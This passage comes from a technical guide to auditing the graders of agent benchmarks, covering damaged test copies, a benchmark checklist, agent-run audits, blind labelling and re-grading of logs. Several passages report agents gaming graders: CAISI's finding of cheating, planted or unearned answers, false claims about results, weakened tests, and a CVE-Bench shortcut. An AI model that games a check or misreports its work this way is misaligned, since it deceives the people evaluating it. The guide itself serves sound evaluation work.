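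**Damaged copies** of correct work are the best test for false passes. Scale AI's 38 graders had all given the reference solution full marks, but none failed a document with a corrupted key figure. A developer should try at least a wrong value, a missing part and an unrequested extra change, since a grader can be good at catching one kind of damage and poor at another. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) made such copies of correct runs on AppWorld and on WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks in ServiceNow's software. The graders rejected 252 of the 261 runs with missing or wrong work, and the changes in the other nine turned out to be harmless.

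Both graders passed runs that made extra changes. AppWorld's grader passed runs that sent a payment request twice or added a song to a queue twice, in all six tasks built from two templates. WorkArena's grader, when it ran once after the form was sent, passed all 36 runs that had filled in an unrequested field. For AppWorld, one added check on the number of new records per template rejected all six duplicates and still passed the correct runs. Abrich chose the edits after reading the graders' code, so these counts show that the gaps exist but not how often agents make such changes.

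Someone has to confirm that a damaged copy is really wrong. In each of the nine harmless edits, the agent had skipped a field whose default value was already correct. Zhang and colleagues ran into the same problem with Terminal-Bench, where agents work at a command line. They cut reference solutions short or altered the solutions' output files, and the benchmark's tests accepted 44 of the 133 results. On inspection, 34 of the 44 still met every requirement, so the other ten, on six tasks, were false passes.

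A judge needs the same tests, run more than once. MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, uses one judge for all 500 tasks. Zhang and colleagues found that the judge changed its verdict on 72 tasks when it graded identical input twice, and rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference on 47. Its instructions allow numbers to be off by 5%, but it failed numbers that were 4% off on 100 tasks and passed numbers that were 6% off on 40.

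The test runs can have gaps too. To look for them, Zhang and colleagues deleted one check at a time from some of the graders and graded the test runs again. If every verdict stays the same, no test run depends on the deleted check, and the developer needs another damaged copy to test it.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Someone still has to think of the faults to test for. Zhu and colleagues' Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which they drew up after reviewing 17 widely used benchmarks and earlier reports of faults, is a good place to start. It has three parts:

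- **Task validity** has ten items about the tools, the environment and the set-up. For example, the developer should keep the answers out of the agent's reach, provide a program that solves each task, and investigate when agents fail easy tasks or pass only hard ones.
- **Outcome validity** depends on the type of grader. String matching should handle the word "not", for instance, and a judge needs evidence that it agrees with people.
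- **Reporting** has 13 items, including open code, statistical uncertainty, simple baselines, and an estimate of how much any known fault affects the score.

The researchers applied the checklist to ten benchmarks and gave one point for each item met. The checklist's website, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* by Zhu, Jin and colleagues, lists the results as percentages of the items that apply.

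| Benchmark | Task validity | Outcome validity | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench (data science) | 90 | 100 | 92 |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 100 | 100 | 69 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 60 | 100 | 54 |
| τ-bench (customer service) | 100 | 50 | 46 |
| OSWorld (desktop tasks) | 80 | 67 | 46 |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance coding) | 80 | 50 | 54 |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixes) | 100 | 50 | 31 |
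| BIRD (database queries) | 60 | 50 | 46 |
| WebArena (websites) | 40 | 50 | 46 |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | 80 | 0 | 54 |

Zhu and colleagues examined ten benchmarks and found faults in task validity in seven, in outcome validity in seven, and in reporting in all ten. Earlier sections covered the faults in τ-bench, WebArena and OSWorld. Zhu and colleagues also found that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer without solving any task. KernelBench overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points because its random tests varied the numbers in the input but not the input's shape.

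The checklist is more useful for deciding what to test than for ranking benchmarks. Its percentages weight every item equally, so a trivial fault lowers a benchmark's score as much as a disastrous one. They also depend on what the reviewers noticed. SWE-bench Verified has full marks for task validity, but OpenAI's engineers later found tasks whose tests require details missing from the task descriptions.

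Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to revise CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in web applications. One check had accepted signs that the agent had tried a certain attack, even if the attack failed, which inflated success rates by 32.5 points. In trial runs, agents then passed another check suspiciously often because they had found a shortcut. Closing it lowered success rates by a further 10%. According to the paper's summary, the checklist reduced the overestimate by 33 points, which matches the effect of the first fault alone.

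### Audits by AI agents

Applying a checklist by hand to thousands of tasks is slow. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an agent instead, Claude Opus 4.7 in the Claude Code scaffold. For each task, the agent reads the instructions, environment files, tests and reference. It reports each suspected fault with its severity, the file that shows it and a possible fix. In a second mode, it also reads stored logs of agents attempting the task.

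The agent reported a major fault, meaning one that makes the task unsolvable, in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks across 168 benchmarks. The share was 14.1% for coding benchmarks and 42.2% for safety benchmarks. These are suspected faults, so the accuracy of these figures depends on the agent's precision, which Wang and colleagues checked by hand on a sample.

| Sample of major faults | Reports checked | Correct | Correct or partly correct |
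|---|---|---|---|
| 12 leading benchmarks, without logs | 56 | 73% | 91% |
| SWE-bench Verified, with logs | 25 | 92% | 96% |

Logs probably help, but the two samples come from different benchmarks, so we can't attribute the whole difference to logs. In a more direct comparison on eight benchmarks, the agent without logs found only about half of the major faults that it found with them.

Recall is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of a benchmark's faults. Wang and colleagues estimated it using 21 faults in Terminal-Bench 2 that its maintainers had fixed independently. The agent found 14 of them, or 17 counting partial matches, so it missed roughly a fifth to a third.

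Zhang and colleagues used a stricter procedure on 82 public tasks from Agents' Last Exam. One agent reported 723 suspected faults, and a second agent tried to refute them. This left 158, as the second agent dismissed most of the others as intended behaviour or exaggerated. The researchers then tested 70 of the remaining faults by grading actual solutions. The scores confirmed 36 faults, refuted two and were inconclusive for the other 32. At least one fault was confirmed in 27 of the 82 tasks. The grader for one data-processing task gave full marks to a solution that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer".

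Of the 158 surviving faults, 91 made the grader too lenient and 29 made it too strict. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* has the opposite pattern, with 24 false fails and two false passes among 28 defects. Much of the difference is probably due to how the two audits searched for faults. In the second audit, the developers had at first blamed the model in all but one case, so they were looking at apparent failures, while Zhang and colleagues' agent was writing bad solutions to see whether they would pass. An audit that uses only one of these approaches will overrepresent one kind of error.

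### Labelling a sample of real runs

People have to label a sample of real agent runs to estimate how often a grader errs on them, because tests with known verdicts can't show that rate.

The developer should randomly sample passes and fails separately, spreading both over tasks and agents, because a simple random sample from a hard benchmark would contain very few passes. The labellers need the task, the full log, the final files, written definitions of success and the option to answer "can't tell". Two people should label each run independently before they discuss it. Practising first on a few runs that are left out of the results also helps.

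Labellers shouldn't see the grader's verdict. In *TeamBench* (2026), three language models judged the same 285 runs with and without seeing the verdict. Their agreement with each other, measured by a multi-rater version of kappa, was 0.74 when they could see it and 0.07 when they couldn't. People may be less suggestible, but Rosset and colleagues' annotators also changed many labels after reading a judge's reasoning.

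Small samples can miss rare errors. If people check 30 passes and find nothing wrong, the true share of false passes could still be nearly 10%.

### 150 recorded failures

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of labelling to 150 public runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. They drew the runs at random within each benchmark, balancing agents or types of application, and practised on eight others. They labelled each run as a real failure, a false fail, a broken task, or unclear.

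GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model first labelled all 150 runs independently, using the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots. Two groups of people then labelled the 74 runs on which the models disagreed, either about the verdict or about why the agent had failed, and 30 runs on which they agreed. Neither group saw the models' labels or the other group's. If the two groups agreed on a run, their label was final; otherwise, a majority vote decided it. The other 46 runs kept the label that both models had given.

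| Benchmark | Runs | False fails | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

Overall, 10.7% of the verdicts were false fails and 4.7% came from broken tasks; the 95% interval for the total was 10% to 22%. WebArena's grader rejected a correct list of book recommendations. AssistantBench, which uses the live web, sent agents to search engines that no longer worked or required proof that the user was human. One OSWorld task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery.

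The samples from individual benchmarks are too small to rank the benchmarks. WebArena's 5 out of 23 is compatible with a true share from 10% to 42%, and WorkArena's 0 out of 24 with one as high as 14%.

Lù and colleagues found that rule-based web graders rejected 44% of successful runs. That figure has a different denominator from the 10.7%, so the two need not conflict. If a quarter of all runs succeed, a grader with the precision and recall measured in that study would wrongly fail 11% of all runs, and those would make up about 13% of its fails.

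The result also depends on who labels the runs. On the 104 runs that everyone labelled, the share of wrong verdicts was 7.7% according to Claude, 13.5% according to both GPT-5.5 and one group of people, and 20.2% according to the other group. The kappa between the two groups was 0.59, but these runs were harder than average because they included every disagreement between the models. Without screenshots, both models found fewer false fails (8 instead of 14 for GPT-5.5, and 6 instead of 10 for Claude).

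Dong and colleagues didn't examine any passes, so their study, like the review of WebArena-Lite, doesn't show whether the benchmarks are too harsh overall. A grader that passed half of all bad work could produce the same table. Dong and colleagues say an audit of passes still has to be done.

### Four checks on recorded passes

Sediqin and colleagues took the opposite approach and asked which recorded passes deserve trust. They examined 84 passes by five agents on 50 tasks from Agents' Last Exam and applied four checks:

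1. **Reproduction.** The benchmark's own grader must pass the saved output again.
2. **Origin of the answer.** The values that earned credit must come from something the agent computed or legitimately read, rather than from nowhere.
3. **Honesty.** The agent must not have made a serious false claim about its result.
4. **Stability.** Five repeats of the task must all fall in the same score band.

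The first and last checks use fixed rules, while the other two also need a language model, which votes three times.

| Requirement | Passes left |
|---|---|
| Recorded as a pass | 84 |
| Grader reproduces the pass | 50 |
| Repeats are also stable | 34 |
| Answer is also earned and the claim honest | 19 |

Only 19 of the 84 passes (23%) cleared every check, but the other 65 were not necessarily false passes. Ten failed the first check because their graders couldn't be rerun offline, and excluding them raises the share to 19 of 74 (26%). The stability check measures the agent's consistency more than the success of a single run, because an agent that succeeds only once in five attempts has still succeeded once. It is also noisy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed bands on 25% of tasks in one set of repeats and on 46% in another, which used a subset of the same tasks.

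Other failures are harder to excuse. In 23 of the 84 cases, the grader itself returned less than a pass the second time. Some of these may be faults in the replay, like the τ²-bench command that rebuilt its environment wrongly, but each needs an explanation. In 22 cases, some of them among those 23, the agent appeared not to have earned its answer. People reviewed the runs this check flagged for two agents, and all 63 flags (on passes and other runs) were correct. But the check missed many planted answers in a test, catching 36 of 38 of one kind and only 2 of 45 of another.

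The stability check is too lenient in one respect, because it tests only whether the repeats agree with each other, not whether they match the recorded score. One of the 19 trusted passes, by Gemini 3.6 Flash, had a recorded score of 1.0, but all five repeats scored 0.

On Terminal-Bench, the same four checks left 76 of 180 passes, or 42%. Instability was the main reason there, affecting 68 passes.

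How strict a grader should be depends on how the passes will be used. A company choosing an agent for unsupervised work has good reason to require all four. For an accuracy rate, stability belongs in a separate figure such as pass^k, and a false claim in the final message matters only if honest reporting is part of the task. A correct result can deserve a pass even if the agent worked badly. *AgentLens* (2026) classed 122 of 1,136 passing coding runs as "lucky" because of how the agent had worked. Those runs would make bad training examples, but their patches correctly fixed the bugs. None of these checks replaces blind labels on a sample of passes, which are still the most direct way to measure false passes.

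### Re-grading and reading logs after use

Re-grading stored logs can correct old scores, as with HAL's ungraded airline runs, but the net change in a score can be smaller than the share of verdicts that changed. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) re-graded stored runs on RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark of simulated robots, with corrected checks. The success rate of one robot model, Evo-1, fell 2.7 points, from 68.3% to 65.5%, but 5.2% of all verdicts changed. The new checks reversed 5.8% of the successes and 3.9% of the failures. Anyone re-grading logs should therefore read the runs whose verdicts changed as well as compare the totals.

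When there are too many logs to read, it makes sense to start with odd verdicts, such as a strong agent failing an easy task or a weak agent passing a hard one. Cases where two graders disagree are also good ones to check. In *VeriCUA* (2026), a new judge appeared to produce 28 false passes on OSWorld, but on inspection about 18 of them were runs that OSWorld's own grader had failed by mistake.

Finding some problems requires searching many logs. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a systematic analysis of 6,390 logs that found ordinary faults such as broken tool calls and agents that refused the task. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its own logs for cheating and published the results in late 2025. Language models flagged suspicious runs, and people confirmed every case of successful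 cheating that CAISI reported.

CAISI found two kinds of cheating. Some agents obtained information about the solution that the test's designers didn't mean them to have, and others satisfied the grader without doing the task. Successful cheating was fairly rare on most benchmarks, but unsuccessful attempts were much more common. On CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, several models cheated on the same few tasks, which suggests that those tasks had loopholes. The search may have missed cases, so a model with no confirmed cheating may still have cheated.

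The practical advice from this work applies to any search of logs. CAISI began with reviewers that flagged too much, then had people remove the false alarms and refine the instructions. Telling the reviewers the intended solution made them more reliable. Combining several models reduced occasional errors, and asking reviewers for the number of the suspicious message saved people time. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) describes a search that starts with 10 logs, then moves to 20, so that early mistakes waste little work.

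### A small audit of the sales-report grader

Suppose the first version of the sales-task grader has four checks. It checks that the final message contains the total, the spreadsheet holds the 12 orders in any sequence, the director received `memo.docx`, and nobody else received an email. The developer grades six test runs.

| Test run | Should | Does | Cause of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | pass | pass | |
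| Empty run | fail | fail | |
| A colleague's solution, with the memo as a PDF | pass | fail | the grader looks for one file name |
| Total in the memo changed to $42,850 | fail | pass | the grader reads the total only in the final message |
| One order missing from the spreadsheet | fail | fail | |
| Last quarter's sheet deleted | fail | pass | the grader opens only the current sheet |

After repairs, all six verdicts are right. Several agents then produce 120 runs, of which the grader passes 50 and fails 70, for a success rate of 41.7%. Two people label 25 of the passes and 35 of the fails without seeing the verdicts. They find two false passes and seven false fails. Scaled up, that makes 4 false passes and 14 false fails:

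estimated real successes = 50 − 4 + 14 = 60 of 120, or 50%

The 95% interval is about 44% to 56%, so the grader is probably too strict overall.

According to the labellers' notes, in five of the seven false fails the agent had given the spreadsheet a heading row, which the grader counted as a thirteenth order. In both false passes, the chart showed the wrong months, and the grader had no check for the chart. The developer makes the grader skip headings and adds a judge that compares each bar with the correct monthly total.

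Re-grading all 120 stored runs changes 13 verdicts, ten from fail to pass and three from pass to fail. The developer reads all 13 logs and finds the new verdicts correct. The grader now passes 57 runs, or 47.5%.

The first sample can't measure the repaired grader fairly, because the developer used it to choose the repairs. So the two people label 30 of the 60 runs they haven't seen, 15 that the grader passed and 15 that it failed. They find no false passes and one false fail, where the agent had shared the memo as a link. The lack of false passes is encouraging but not conclusive, because if 18% of the grader's passes were false, a sample of 15 would still contain none about one time in 20.

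### What to publish beside the score

Readers need enough information to judge the score and, ideally, to repeat the audit:

- the versions of the grader, the tasks and the scaffold
- the number of runs, the graded fraction, and how the score counts crashes and timeouts
- the results of the tests with known verdicts, including what failed before repair
- the number of passes and fails that people labelled, how they chose them, whether the labelling was blind, and how many verdicts were wrong in each group
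- every verdict that a later correction changed
- known faults, with an estimate of their effect
- the verdict for each task, and the logs with screenshots and final files, or a representative part of them if the tasks have to stay secret.

If the audit shows that a score is better read as a bound, the developer should say so next to the number. *TensorBench* (2026), a coding benchmark, used two language models to check 1,393 runs for problems such as empty patches and weakened tests. These problems were rare for five of the seven agents, but common enough for Qwen3 and Gemini 3.1 that *TensorBench* describes their pass rates, 22.1% and 31.7%, as looser upper bounds than the others.

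For the sales task, a short note would be enough: "Version 3 of the grader passed 57 of 120 runs (47.5%). After the last repair, two people checked 15 passes and 15 fails without seeing the grader's verdicts and found one error, a false fail. The grader still rejects memos shared as links. Logs, files and the 13 changed verdicts are available."
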